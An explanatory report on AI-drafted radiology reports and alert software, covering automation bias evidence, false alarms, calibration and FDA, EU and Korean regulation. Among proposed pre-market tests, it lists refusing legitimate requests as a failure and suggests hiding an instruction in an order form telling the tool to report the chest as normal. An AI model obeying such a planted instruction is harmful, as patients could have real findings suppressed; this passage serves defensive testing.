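Tests in which doctors search for errors without writing the report suggest the best they could do. In an experiment that Yi and colleagues describe, radiologists looked for omissions, insertions, spelling mistakes and left-right confusions that researchers had put into 200 reports. Senior radiologists found 89.3%, and attending radiologists and residents found 80.0%. In *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*, residents found only about half of the errors, and between a quarter and a half of the critical omissions. Unlike a radiologist working through a list of drafts, these readers knew there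 were errors to find.

*RadMatch* (2026) shows that radiologists can miss errors in reports that contain many. Four board-certified radiologists reviewed reports into which the researchers had inserted up to seven errors, without knowing how many. On reports with five to seven, they logged an average of 4.2 errors per reading. Even if all of these were planted errors, the radiologists found between 60% and 84% of those inserted. They judged 71% of the hallucinations they found to be clinically insignificant, although the researchers had intended every inserted error to be significant. Invented findings, such as a mild degenerative change, are often harmless. Only 9% of the logged errors were omissions, but this share also depends on how many omissions the researchers planted, so it does not measure how often the radiologists caught them.

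Some evidence suggests that catching more errors takes more time. *Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* (2026) describes one radiologist who reviewed 100 AI-written reports twice, two weeks apart. The first time, the radiologist saw each report and its X-ray and found significant errors in 8 reports. The second time, the radiologist could also read the model's region-by-region reasoning and found errors in the same 8 reports and 3 more. The median review time rose from 24.5 to 42.5 seconds, which adds roughly half an hour over 100 reports. A second look might have found some of the 3 additional faulty reports even without the reasoning.

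Several recent studies of AI-drafted reports instead measured reporting time and radiologists' opinions. In *NV-Reason-CT* (2026), editable AI reports cut the time to report a CT scan from 26.25 to 13.13 minutes. In *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (2025), the time for an abnormal chest X-ray fell from about 5.5 to 2.5 minutes. Both teams asked the radiologists whether the AI had biased them, but people are poor judges of this, since a radiologist who accepted an error without noticing would answer no.

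By contrast, *AI Drafts Cut Radiology Report Errors* (Yesil, 2026) reports that clinicians who drafted reports with Aidoc's First Read made significantly fewer major errors in a larger test on more than 20,000 CT and chest X-ray images. Drafts can prevent mistakes as well as introduce them, and a lower total may still include errors that a radiologist would not have made alone.

Readers can also reject correct AI drafts. In *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze* (2025), residents and medical students working from AI-prefilled reports were less accurate than the AI alone, so they must have been wrong more often than right when they overruled it.

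A radiologist using a good drafting model will also see errors much less often than the people in these experiments. With the best model that Lim and colleagues tested, only about one draft in 300 contained an unsupported statement, so a radiologist may sign hundreds of drafts without such an error before one appears. Experiments that put errors in half the drafts can't show how carefully the radiologist would be reading by then.

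### What false alarms cost

Software that raises alerts on urgent scans has been in use longer than report drafting, so there is better evidence of how its errors affect daily work. *Deep Learning to Detect Intracranial Hemorrhage in a National Teleradiology Program* (2024) examined software that flags bleeding in the head at a US practice whose radiologists read scans remotely. The software had a sensitivity of 75.6% and a specificity of 92.1%. Only 2.7% of the scans showed a bleed, so, as in the earlier example of the 1,000 chest X-rays, many alerts were false. About four in five were wrong (a positive predictive value of 21.1%).

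| Head CT scans after the software's introduction | Number | Mean reading time |
|---|---|---|
| No bleed, no alert | 52,281 | 8 min 38 s |
| No bleed, false alert | 4,464 | 9 min 40 s |
| Bleed, alert | 1,192 | 13 min 34 s |
| Bleed, no alert | 384 | 14 min 23 s |

A scan with a false alert took 62 seconds longer to read than a normal scan without one. Over 4,464 such scans, this adds up to about 77 hours, or nearly four minutes for each correct alert. The alerts may not have caused all of the delay, because calcium deposits and blurring from movement can trigger the software and would probably slow the reading anyway. Scans with bleeds that the software missed also took longer to read than those with bleeds it flagged. The researchers concluded that the delays might outweigh the benefits where there are many scans and few bleeds. The share of alerts that are false is lower in other settings.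 *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection*, which pools many studies, puts it at around 40% to 50% among unselected emergency patients.

Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian (2026), in *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, surveyed 65 radiologists in a national teleradiology practice who had access to the tool. Only 18.5% found false alerts rare enough to be acceptable, and 10.8% thought the tool saved them time. Almost a third agreed that frequent false alerts made them second-guess their decisions, and about the same share felt legally vulnerable if they overrode the tool.

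A radiologist quoted in *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software*, a study in Britain's National Health Service (NHS), would have called some young patients' chest X-rays normal, but asked a colleague to check them because the software had flagged the area where vessels enter the lung. Less experienced readers are easier to sway. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, false alerts cut the share of brain scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable from 63.3% to 23.3%, while very experienced readers' ratings did not change. Each group had only 30 such readings.

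In breast screening, a false alarm can lead to a woman being recalled for more tests. AI does not always increase recalls. Diagnostic Imaging describes a comparison of AI with ordinary double reading, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. With AI, the recall rate was similar, but 17.9% of recalled women had cancer, up from 14.9%, and radiologists spent 43% less time on normal mammograms. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) describes another workflow in which recalls rose from 9.06% to 10.4% of women, and the share of recalled women with cancer rose from 3.38% to 3.89%. By those figures, about 12 more women per thousand were recalled without having cancer, although the software also helped general radiologists find more cancers.

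### Whether false alarms make readers ignore true ones

Of the radiologists in the head CT survey, 50.8% trusted the tool when it agreed with them and 3.1% trusted it when it conflicted with their first impression. An alert about an overlooked bleed can help only if the radiologist takes it seriously, and these answers suggest that many would not. However, the survey asked about attitudes and did not check what the radiologists did.

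In the Swedish trial ScreenTrustCAD, nearly 55,000 women each had a mammogram read by two radiologists and an AI program. According to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, the radiologists recalled 4.6% of the women flagged only by the AI and 14.2% of those flagged by only one radiologist. Yet 22% of the women recalled after an AI flag had cancer, compared with 3.4% of those recalled after a radiologist's flag.

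Part of that difference may come from selection, since radiologists who recalled only the most suspicious AI flags would be expected to find cancer in a high share of them. Counting cancers per flag is a fairer comparison. The radiologists found about one cancer for every 100 AI flags (4.6 × 0.22) and about half a cancer for every 100 flags by a single radiologist (14.2 × 0.034). AI flags therefore yielded about twice as many cancers, even though the radiologists acted on them a third as often. Showing whether the radiologists also dismissed cancers would require knowing what happened later to the women they did not recall. The trial did not vary the number of false alarms, so it can't show that false alarms caused the distrust.

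*A prospective comparison of two computer aided detection systems* compared programs with different false alarm rates in colonoscopy, where software marks possible growths on live video of the bowel. The study included about 3,000 patients, and both programs had detected every growth in standalone tests. Only the program with fewer false alarms, at 0.6%, significantly improved the doctors' detection rate over working without software. The researchers concluded that more false alarms could make the software less effective. This supports but does not prove a similar effect in radiology, because the programs differed in other ways too and a moving video is unlike a still scan.

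### Omissions that reassure the reader

A program with few false alarms can still do harm if readers take an unmarked image to be normal. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, measured this with ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers assessed 60 mammograms without AI and, six weeks later, the same ones with a commercial AI program. Cameras tracked their eyes. The researchers chose the mammograms so that the program missed the cancer in 14 and marked something harmless in another 14.

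On the 14 cancers the program missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% alone and 39% with the program. The readers made fewer eye fixations per second on these cases when using the program (0.44 against 0.47), which fits a less thorough search. This drop of about 6% probably doesn't explain the whole loss of sensitivity, though. Some readers may have looked at the cancer and decided it was harmless because the program hadn't marked it.

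False marks did much less harm. On the 14 mammograms with a harmless mark, the readers' specificity rose from 21% alone to 39% with the program. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area when working alone, but only two did with the program. The program had marked three areas on it, but with low suspicion scores of 10% and 35%, which may have reassured the readers. Readings took longer when there were more marks, with a median of 25 seconds for no marks and 34 seconds for four or more.

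The effect of the omissions on a screening programme depends on how many cancers the software misses. Suppose it marks 900 of 1,000 cancers and misses 100, and the readers behave as they did in the NHS experiment. They would find 71 of the 100 unmarked cancers without the software but 39 with it, so they would miss 32 more. To make up for that, the marks would have to help readers find at least 32 more of the other 900 cancers, an improvement of 3.6 percentage points. This calculation doesn't depend on the false alarm rate, so a program with almost no false alarms could still leave patients worse off.

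The readers always used the program in their second session, and the test set contained far more AI mistakes than ordinary screening would, so the size of the loss in practice is uncertain. Older research found an effect in the same direction. *Source-Dependent Deference* cites a study in which wrong prompts from earlier detection software made readers miss cancers they had found unaided. In the NHS chest X-ray study, one radiologist worried that staff "might be falsely reassured" if the software missed subtle abnormalities.

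Draft reports carry a similar risk. A draft that misses a collapsed lung usually includes a phrase such as "No pneumothorax", which reassures the radiologist more explicitly than the absence of a mark on the image.

### Reading first and opening the AI output afterwards

A common proposal is to have the radiologist interpret the scan before seeing the AI's output. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Filippo Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan, calls this "the cheapest available protection" against anchoring, the tendency to adjust one's judgement towards an answer one has already seen.

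His own experiment, described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, gives little support for that. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms, and the researchers shifted 30% of the AI's suggested categories by one step without telling the radiologists. When the suggestion came first, the radiologists followed the wrong category in 65 of 180 readings (36.1%). When they read the mammogram before seeing the suggestion, they changed a correct answer to the wrong one in 61 of 180 (33.9%). Physicians in the Johns Hopkins experiment also read each X-ray without advice first, and wrong advice still misled most of them.

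A first reading may therefore protect more through the record it leaves than through independence. If radiologists must write down their first impression, as Pesapane and colleagues suggest, a department can later count how often the AI led them to change a right answer to a wrong one. The argument for a first reading is stronger for omissions, although these experiments did not test it. A radiologist who has already noted a collapsed lung would see at once that the draft leaves it out. However, a full first reading takes up some of the time that drafts save.

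The Milan team's radiologists followed wrong advice about half as often when they also saw heat maps, in 17.8% of readings when the AI's suggestion came first and 17.2% when it came second. This is more favourable than the earlier evidence on explanations, and the design may have helped. The heat map session always came last, so the radiologists had already read each mammogram twice. The team had altered the category but apparently not the heat map, so a map that highlighted something harmless could have exposed the false category. But when a model makes the mistake itself, its heat map may support that mistake.

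### Marking what the AI is unsure about

If software could flag its doubtful answers, radiologists could concentrate on those. Thomas Dratsch, quoted in RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), proposes showing the software's confidence in each suggestion. This depends on calibration, meaning that the stated confidence matches how often the software is right. In the Johns Hopkins experiment, physicians reacted to confidence figures that the researchers had chosen at random.

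Researchers at Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands tested a rule for sharing mammogram reading between AI and radiologists on 41,469 past screening examinations, according to Particle News. The AI would decide the cases it was confident about, and two radiologists would read the rest. Radiologists would have read only 61.9% of the examinations, while the cancer detection rate (6.6 per 1,000) and the recall rate (23.6 per 1,000) would have stayed close to those of ordinary double reading (6.7 and 23.9). Because the researchers used past cases, their analysis does not show how radiologists would behave if they knew that every case they received was difficult.

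Another framework, presented at a radiology conference in December 2026, shows readers how reliable the AI's interpretation of a mammogram is. Hall (2026), in *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias*, reports a sensitivity of 93% and a negative predictive value of 94.6%, so 5.4% of its negative results were wrong. In ordinary screening, fewer than one woman in 100 has cancer, so a tool that called every mammogram normal would have a negative predictive value above 99%. The test set must therefore have contained a much higher proportion of cancers than ordinary screening does. Neither figure measures automation bias. Measuring it would require comparing radiologists with and without the reliability display on cases the AI got wrong.

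For draft reports, the equivalent would be to highlight uncertain sentences. Acosta and colleagues' software highlighted abnormal findings instead. To help radiologists catch omissions, a developer could also highlight doubtful statements of normality, such as "No pneumothorax". If too many sentences are highlighted, radiologists may start to ignore the highlighting too.

### Raising the alert threshold

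A hospital can reduce false alarms by raising the score at which software gives an alert. Hall (2025), in *Large Mammography Study Shows Mixed Results with AI in Breast Cancer Screening*, reports that counting intermediate-risk mammograms as positive led to significantly more recalls and false positives than radiologists produced. The colonoscopy study also supports reducing alarms.

In 10,000 scans, 270 of which show a bleed, the head CT software would give 204 correct alerts and 769 false ones and miss 66 bleeds at its measured accuracy. If a higher threshold raised specificity to 97% and lowered sensitivity to 65%, the software would give 176 correct alerts and 292 false ones, and the share of correct alerts would rise from 21% to 38%. But it would miss 94 bleeds, 28 more than before, and radiologists would read those scans without an alert.

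Taib and colleagues draw nearly the opposite conclusion from their eye-tracking results. They advise developers to minimize missed cancers, because readers can dismiss a false mark but often overlook an unmarked cancer. They also advise doing this without adding marks, which slow reading. Changing the threshold can't achieve both at a fixed level of accuracy, so a hospital has to decide which error its radiologists handle worse. A higher threshold mainly saves time if radiologists read every scan in full regardless of the software's output, but it would also lead them to miss more bleeds if they read unmarked scans less carefully.

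## What the US Food and Drug Administration asks for

A company needs FDA authorisation to sell software that interprets medical images in the United States, but the agency has not yet decided what evidence it wants for software that writes reports. On 18 August 2026 it published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper outlining a possible scheme. The paper is not guidance, and the FDA states on the paper's web page that it does not propose a change of policy or communicate what evidence the agency expects in future applications. The FDA also states there that the paper leaves open whether the agency has the legal authority to do what the paper describes.

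### How the FDA clears older imaging AI

US law sorts medical devices into three classes, from Class I (low risk) to Class III (high risk). According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, AI devices have mostly fallen into Class II and reached the market through a 510(k) notification. The American Hospital Association, cited by 24x7, says more than 96% of AI devices came through 510(k). In a 510(k), the maker argues that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale (the predicate). A new kind of device with low or moderate risk can take the De Novo route instead, and later products can cite that device as their predicate. Class III devices need premarket approval, which requires clinical evidence.

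For a program that flags suspected bleeding on head CT scans, the maker names an earlier program of the same kind as the predicate and sets pass marks before testing. It then tests the software alone on scans with known answers, in a standalone study. If the program flags 180 of 200 scans with bleeds, its sensitivity is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 85% to 93%, so it would comfortably meet a pass mark of 80%. For software that marks lesions or suggests diagnoses, makers often add a reader study.

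Software that drafts reports fits the 510(k) process badly because it can produce many findings in variable wording and has no obvious predicate. The Hospital Association complains that the process limits how many uses a maker can apply for at once, and a full report could involve dozens. MedTech Dive reports that the FDA acknowledges a generative device may have too many possible inputs and outputs to test.

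The Congressional Research Service also points out that the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same. But a drafting tool might depend on another company's model, which that company could update without the toolmaker's involvement.

### From the 2024 committee to the 2026 paper

The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, first met on 20 and 21 November 2024 to discuss generative AI devices. According to the FDA's summary, Troy Tazbaz, then head of its Digital Health Center of Excellence, wanted the agency to consider safety and performance from design through use after sale. RAPS, the professional society for regulatory staff, reports that committee members wanted applications to describe the intended patients and setting, and to include estimates of uncertainty for both the data and the model.

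The groups that gave evidence disagreed about how much regulation had to change. Public Citizen, a consumer organisation, asked for oversight "more stringent and demanding than current requirements". *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that the manufacturers' association AdvaMed considered the agency's existing powers sufficient. The American College of Radiology, which represents more than 40,000 radiologists and related specialists, replied that the FDA needed to update its pathways.

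The committee met again in November 2025, this time on digital mental health devices. Many observers expected draft guidance to follow, but the FDA instead published a 30-page discussion paper with 26 questions. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's briefing, compares this with the agency's treatment of AI in general, which began with a discussion paper in 2019, followed by an action plan in 2021 and the main guidance years later. On that timetable, formal rules for generative devices could still be years away.

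The FDA can also develop policy through individual decisions. In about 2020, it first accepted predetermined change control plans, in which a maker gets advance agreement for specified future updates. Congress authorised these plans several years later. The first company to get a report-drafting tool authorised may therefore do more than the discussion paper to settle what evidence the FDA requires.

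### The two-axis risk grid

The agency starts from the position that it "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices". Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a detailed account by a consultancy that prepares device applications, quotes this line from the discussion paper. The evidence required would depend on a function's place on a grid, not on whether it contains a language model.

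One axis of the grid is the activity the software performs. It runs from non-directive information, such as a heart disease risk score, to information that directs an action, such as advice to go to the emergency department, then to actions under a clinician's supervision, and finally to fully autonomous actions. The other axis is the consequence of relying on a wrong output, from limited to severe. Advice to put hydrocortisone on poison ivy is low on the grid and advice on adjusting an insulin dose is high, although both only provide information. Among autonomous functions, prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat carries less risk than ordering clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

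The FDA would look at what the output does, not how the maker labels it. An instruction would still count as one if the chatbot added "talk to your doctor." Reviewers would assess a chatbot over a realistic conversation, since a conversation that begins with general information can drift into giving directions. Sending too many people to emergency care would also count as a harm. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) mentions the agency's concern about measurements and signal processing, where users may have no way to check whether the output is right.

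Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, compares the grid with ISO 14971, the international standard for managing device risk, which defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. As software becomes more autonomous, people oversee it less, so a wrong output is more likely to cause harm. This reasoning depends on oversight catching errors, which the experiments on automation bias give reason to doubt.

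Covington points out that the FDA does not explain how the grid corresponds to Classes I to III, or how much testing each part of it would require. The paper also does not specify which generative functions are devices. This question matters less for imaging, because the legal exemption for clinical decision support software does not cover software that analyses medical images.

### Ten benchmarking elements

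The FDA's proposed method for judging a device before sale draws on how doctors are assessed. No exam covers every case a doctor will meet, so medicine relies on exams, supervised practice and periodic reassessment. Device assessment would begin with benchmarking, which means running many reusable tests outside patient care. The maker would test the final product as users will see it, rather than the underlying model. According to Innolitics, the maker would choose from ten elements based on the product's use and risk.

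| Group | Element | What the tests would look for |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising emergencies | Delay in escalating, false reassurance, too few or too many referrals |
| Safety | Staying within scope | Response to trick inputs, drift in long conversations, refusing legitimate requests |
| Safety | Calibration, uncertainty and deferral to clinicians | False confidence, especially on contested or outdated information |
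| Clinical proficiency | Clinical knowledge | Current guidelines, drug interactions, special patient groups |
| Clinical proficiency | Gathering and analysing information | Incomplete lists of possible diagnoses, missing follow-up questions, settling too early |
| Clinical proficiency | Numbers and measurements | Dose calculations, unit conversions, implausible values |
| Clinical proficiency | Communication | Clarity for the reader, coercive language, automation bias |
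| Generalizability | Robustness | Different answers on repeated runs or after rewording |
| Generalizability | Subgroups | Differences by demographics, dialect, accent and literacy |
| Agentic conduct | Acting through other software | Unsafe plans, unnoticed tool errors, irreversible steps without human approval |

Calibration is among the safety elements, so a maker could not treat it as optional. Many general-purpose models that read images have been poorly calibrated. But most of the examples suit a chatbot better than an imaging tool. An X-ray model's accuracy may depend more on the scanner, or on whether staff took the film at the bedside, than on a patient's accent.

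The maker would have to set its methods and pass marks beforehand, and the people judging the answers would have to be independent of both the maker and the developer of the underlying model. A language model could serve as the judge if it were equally independent. Innolitics welcomes this because it would save radiologists time. Instead of grading 10,000 reports themselves, they could grade 1,000 to prepare an automated judge, which would grade the rest. But even the best automated judge that Kontogeorgis and colleagues tested would pass some reports that radiologists would reject.

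According to *Performance Assessment Strategies for Generative AI Applications in Healthcare* (2025), the main advantage of shared tests is that they allow direct comparison of models on the same data and measures. The FDA recognises that a model may have trained on the questions in a public test set, that scores may bunch near the maximum, and that the cases may not resemble real patients. A shared test that an independent body kept secret would avoid the first problem, but someone would have to keep writing new cases for it.

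Lenz considers benchmarking and clinical confirmation new names for the familiar steps of verification (checking that a product meets its specification) and validation (checking that it does its job for users). She also notes a more basic gap in the paper, which doesn't discuss how to write requirements for a device whose output varies. Pass marks should follow from the requirements a maker sets at the design stage. A pass mark as loose as the 12-of-14 rule for X-ray reports would let dangerous drafts through.

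### Five forms of clinical confirmation

Benchmarks can't show how a device will perform with real patients and busy staff, so the FDA proposes a second step and lists five approaches in order of increasing rigour and patient exposure.

| Approach | What happens |
|---|---|
| Retrospective evaluation | The device processes stored data from real patients, with synthetic cases where real ones are scarce |
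| Shadow deployment | The device runs during live care, but its output stays hidden from those treating the patient |
| Standardised patient interactions | Trained actors play patients |
| Clinician adjudication | Clinicians judge the device's output on real cases |
| Prospective study | Researchers follow new patients under a plan set in advance, sometimes with random assignment |

Northwestern's test of its collapsed-lung flag was in effect a shadow deployment. The Seoul comparison of five report-writing models combined retrospective evaluation with clinician adjudication. The FDA indicates that it might not require a prospective study for every device.

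Where there is no single right answer, the FDA suggests comparing a device with the consensus of a panel of clinicians or with "a median clinician in practice". The choice makes a large difference. Suppose five radiologists miss 2%, 3%, 4%, 6% and 9% of important findings. A tool that missed 4% would match the median radiologist, even though two of the five did better. If the tool were instead compared with the findings a panel agreed on after discussing each case, every finding it missed would count against it.

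### The scheme applied to a chest X-ray drafting tool

The FDA has published no such example for radiology, so the placements, thresholds and sample sizes here are the writer's own illustration. Suppose a company wants to sell a tool that drafts reports on adult chest X-rays, and a radiologist checks, edits and signs every draft.

The tool takes no action itself. "No pneumothorax" is information, while "recommend CT" directs an action, so a tool that writes both belongs at the action-directing level. The case for a higher level would be stronger if the hospital let emergency doctors read drafts before a radiologist had signed them, because those doctors are less able to check the text. On the other axis, the severe cases should decide the placement, because a missed collapsed lung can be fatal even though a missed degenerative change in the spine has limited consequences.

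The company would probably argue for a lower position because a radiologist reviews everything, but the strength of that argument depends on how well the radiologist reviews the drafts. In the NHS experiment on mammograms, experienced readers missed far more cancers when they used software that had failed to mark them than when they read alone. A regulator would therefore have reason to ask for evidence that radiologists find what the drafts leave out.

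For emergencies, the company could test the tool on 300 X-rays with a serious collapsed lung. If the drafts reported 285 of them, the sensitivity would be 95%, with a confidence interval of about 92% to 97%. At the rate Northwestern found, about 1 in 3,000 studies, the company would need nearly 900,000 consecutive X-rays to find 300 such cases. It would have to search hospital archives instead, and cases that are easy to find by searching old reports are often the ones the original radiologist found easy to see.

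To test deferral, the company could set the tool not to draft a report when its uncertainty is high. Suppose 120 of 1,000 drafts would contain a significant error and the tool defers 200 cases. If those 200 include 72 of the faulty drafts, 48 remain among the other 800, and the error rate falls from 12% to 6%. If the tool's uncertainty were unrelated to its errors, the 200 would include only about 24 faulty drafts, and the error rate would stay at about 12%.

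To test robustness, the testers could run each X-ray through the tool ten times, reword the doctor's reason for ordering it, and count how often the drafts contradicted each other. To test scope, they could submit a child's X-ray or a knee X-ray, or hide an instruction in the order form to report the chest as normal. If the tool fetched earlier X-rays from the archive, they would also need to test whether it detected images from the wrong patient.

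Clinical confirmation could begin with stored X-rays from hospitals that supplied no training data, some paired with a same-day CT as the reference. A month or two of shadow deployment would then show how well the tool works with poor-quality X-rays and missing records. Actors playing patients would add little, since the tool never talks to patients. Radiologists could grade the drafts without knowing their source.

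These steps mainly judge the draft, whereas the report that reaches the patient is the joint work of the tool and a radiologist. The company would also need a reader study with realistic omissions, or a prospective study that randomly assigned X-rays to have a draft or not. As with Northwestern's results, finding no significant difference in errors between the two groups would not be enough. A non-inferiority trial instead sets a margin, d, and tests whether drafts raise the rate of serious errors, p, by less than that. For a one-sided 5% test with an 80% chance of success when the true rates are equal, each group needs about

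n ≈ 6.2 × 2p(1 − p) / d²

With p = 2%, a margin of one percentage point requires about 2,400 reports per group, and a margin of half a point requires about 9,700. The FDA asks in the paper how makers should set sample sizes, and the answer will largely determine the cost of bringing such a tool to market.

### Evidence before sale or monitoring afterwards

In the paper's most disputed passage, the FDA says it is considering whether "to accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a generative device's benefits and risks if the maker relies more on monitoring after sale. Monitoring could include periodically repeating the original benchmarks, having independent clinicians review a sample of real outputs, and watching for drift, a gradual change in performance. The agency also asks whether other software could do part of the supervising.

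Innolitics wants lighter requirements before sale in exchange for monitoring afterwards. It argues that a premarket study tests one version of a model on one group of patients, months before launch, at a cost that can bankrupt a small company, while monitoring continues after the model or the patients change. At the 2024 committee meeting, the firm's representative proposed nightly tests on synthetic data specific to each hospital, which could reveal that a supplier had changed the model.

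This argument has some merit, since even a large premarket study provides little information about very rare errors. But sampling real reports has the same limitation. Suppose a group of hospitals drafts 20,000 reports a month and has radiologists re-read 500 of them. One draft in 1,000 contains a serious error, and the group raises an alarm if a month's sample contains three or more, which would happen by chance in about 1.4% of months. If an update then raises the error rate to five in 1,000, the alarm has a 46% chance of sounding in the first month and a 70% chance of sounding by the end of the second. Each month brings about 80 additional faulty drafts, of which radiologists will catch some. If the update only doubled the error rate, the alarm would take about a year on average to sound.

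Nightly benchmarks would catch a sudden change in the model sooner, but they can't measure how radiologists' habits change as they get used to the model. Relying on complaints would be worse, because people don't complain about a missing sentence if they don't know it is missing.

Lenz doubts that the FDA will make the trade. Its guidance on weighing benefits and risks already allows data collected after sale to settle some remaining questions about effectiveness, but in her experience the agency has been reluctant to use that option. She also thinks some of the monitoring ideas may need new legal authority. Under current quality rules, a design change triggers new verification, but a generative device's performance may drift without any discrete change.

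A petition already before the FDA proposes a narrower version of the same arrangement for older software. According to the American College of Radiology, it would let a maker with one cleared device for detection, diagnosis or triage launch similar ones without a 510(k), in exchange for monitoring. The College sent its comments to the FDA in February 2026. The agency is also running a pilot called TEMPO, in which companies collect real-world data while exempt from premarket authorisation. One participant offers therapy by phone through an AI voice agent.

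The trade would work only if companies accepted binding duties after sale, and many have resisted them. When the FDA asked in 2025 how to monitor AI devices in real use, MedTech Dive reported that industry groups opposed universal requirements, while patients wanted stronger reporting. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told the same outlet in 2026 that monitoring standards were "still looser than they should be". She considers vendors responsible for keeping their products working well, but in her experience they do not always do so.

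### Where the products stand

By September 2026 the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component. A spokesperson for its parent department told MedTech Dive that none was a generative AI device. As of early December, there had been no news of a first authorisation.

That count depends on how "generative" is defined. In December 2025 the agency cleared a product from UpDoc, whose software follows up with patients between visits. Innolitics treats the clearance as proof that a narrow language-model function under a clinician's supervision can pass through 510(k). According to Innolitics, the language model conducts the conversation while a fixed protocol determines the medical decisions. The FDA has apparently not counted the product as a generative device. A similar design is hard to imagine for report drafting, where the generated text is the medical content.

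The FDA can clear a device built on a foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt to particular tasks. DeepHealth's cleared detection tool is one example. Because the tool is used for detection, testers can compare its output with known answers, as they would with any older program.

Several drafting tools have instead received a breakthrough device designation. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026) reported in June that Aidoc had received one for First Read, which analyses chest X-rays and writes preliminary report text. A subsidiary of Radiology Partners, a US radiology company, has one for a similar product, and Modella AI has one for a tool that analyses pathology images with clinical data. *FDA Fast-Tracks AI Radiology Report Drafts* (Yesil, 2026) reported on 1 December that the latest recipient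 was Harrison.ai, the developer of Harrison.Rad.

The FDA grants breakthrough device designation to a device that could reasonably be expected to diagnose or treat a life-threatening or irreversibly debilitating condition more effectively, and that meets one further criterion, such as having no approved alternative. The company then gets more frequent contact with the agency and priority review. The designation reflects the device's promise, though a hospital could easily misread "FDA breakthrough device" in a brochure as approval. When it grants the designation, the FDA has not found the device accurate, safe or effective, and the company still can't sell it without clearance or approval.

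Most generative tools on the market avoid FDA-regulated uses, for example by handling administrative work, according to Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive. She said no company really wants to be the test case.

### The October 2026 comments

The FDA accepted comments until 19 October 2026 and received more than 500, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Commenters disagree mainly about who should be responsible for a device's errors and how much discretion reviewers should have.

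The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two axes in principle. The Chamber, whose members include device makers and model developers, wants objective criteria and worked examples for placing a device on the grid, since two companies could otherwise describe similar products differently. It fears that sharp boundaries between regions would tempt companies to design around the categories instead of reducing risk. It also asks the FDA not to let the grid become a new classification system and not to assume that a function is riskier because a patient uses it.

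The Chamber rejects the term "competency" in testing, which suggests a general ability that no device has. It wants makers to show how reliably a device performs defined tasks, where it fails and what uncertainties remain. This could be the more demanding standard for a drafting tool, because a tool with a good average score could still fall short if it missed a high proportion of collapsed lungs. The Chamber also asked for examples of when shadow deployment would provide strong enough evidence to support an application.

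Manufacturers disagree about how much they need guidance from the FDA. Elad Walach, chief executive of Aidoc, told MedTech Dive that specific guidance would be helpful but not critical. Sharif Vakili, chief executive of UpDoc, considers FDA leadership essential because he sees the alternatives as a patchwork of rules or a backlash after bad actors cause harm.

Hospitals and doctors have focused on liability. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that groups representing them want technology companies held responsible for safety and performance because they believe a tool's makers are best placed to evaluate it. This matters for report drafting because radiologists who sign a draft are responsible for any error they missed.

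After the paper appeared, the American College of Radiology told its members that it was preparing a response. Over the previous two years, it had called for pathways adapted to generative AI and for testing where the software will be used. In December 2025 the College stressed governance and local acceptance testing, in which a hospital tries a product on its own patients and scanners before relying on it.

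Testing on a few hundred local films would reveal a large jump in false alarms that a national benchmark could miss, like the one the synthetic X-ray detector showed on images from Indiana. But by the rule of three, a sample that small could not establish that serious omissions are rare. For that, a small hospital would need to rely on the maker's evidence or pool its results with other hospitals.

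## Rules in Europe, South Korea and the United Kingdom

In June 2026 South Korea's Ministry of Food and Drug Safety (MFDS) approved M4CXR, a generative model from Deepnoid that drafts chest X-ray reports. The FDA has yet to authorise a product of this kind. The European Union has written detailed duties for such software but has postponed the AI-specific ones until August 2028. The United Kingdom has few AI-specific rules, and its regulator has been testing products with their makers to find out which rules it needs.

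### How two European laws apply to one product

The Medical Device Regulation (MDR) has governed new devices in the EU since 2021. Software that provides information for diagnosis is in Class IIa, unless a wrong decision could seriously harm the patient's health (Class IIb) or cause death or irreversible harm (Class III). A tool that can omit a collapsed lung from a draft report could fall into either of the higher classes, depending on the intended use its maker states. In all three classes, a notified body (an independent organisation that a national government appoints to assess products) must review the device before the maker can put the CE mark on it and sell it.

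The maker must supply a clinical evaluation, which can draw on its own studies, published research or data on an equivalent device. The MDR sets no minimum sensitivity for diagnostic software. The maker justifies how much clinical evidence is enough, and the notified body decides whether to accept that justification. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, good results on stored scans don't show that software is ready for use under the European rules, because the maker also needs evidence that the software is safe and useful in its intended setting.

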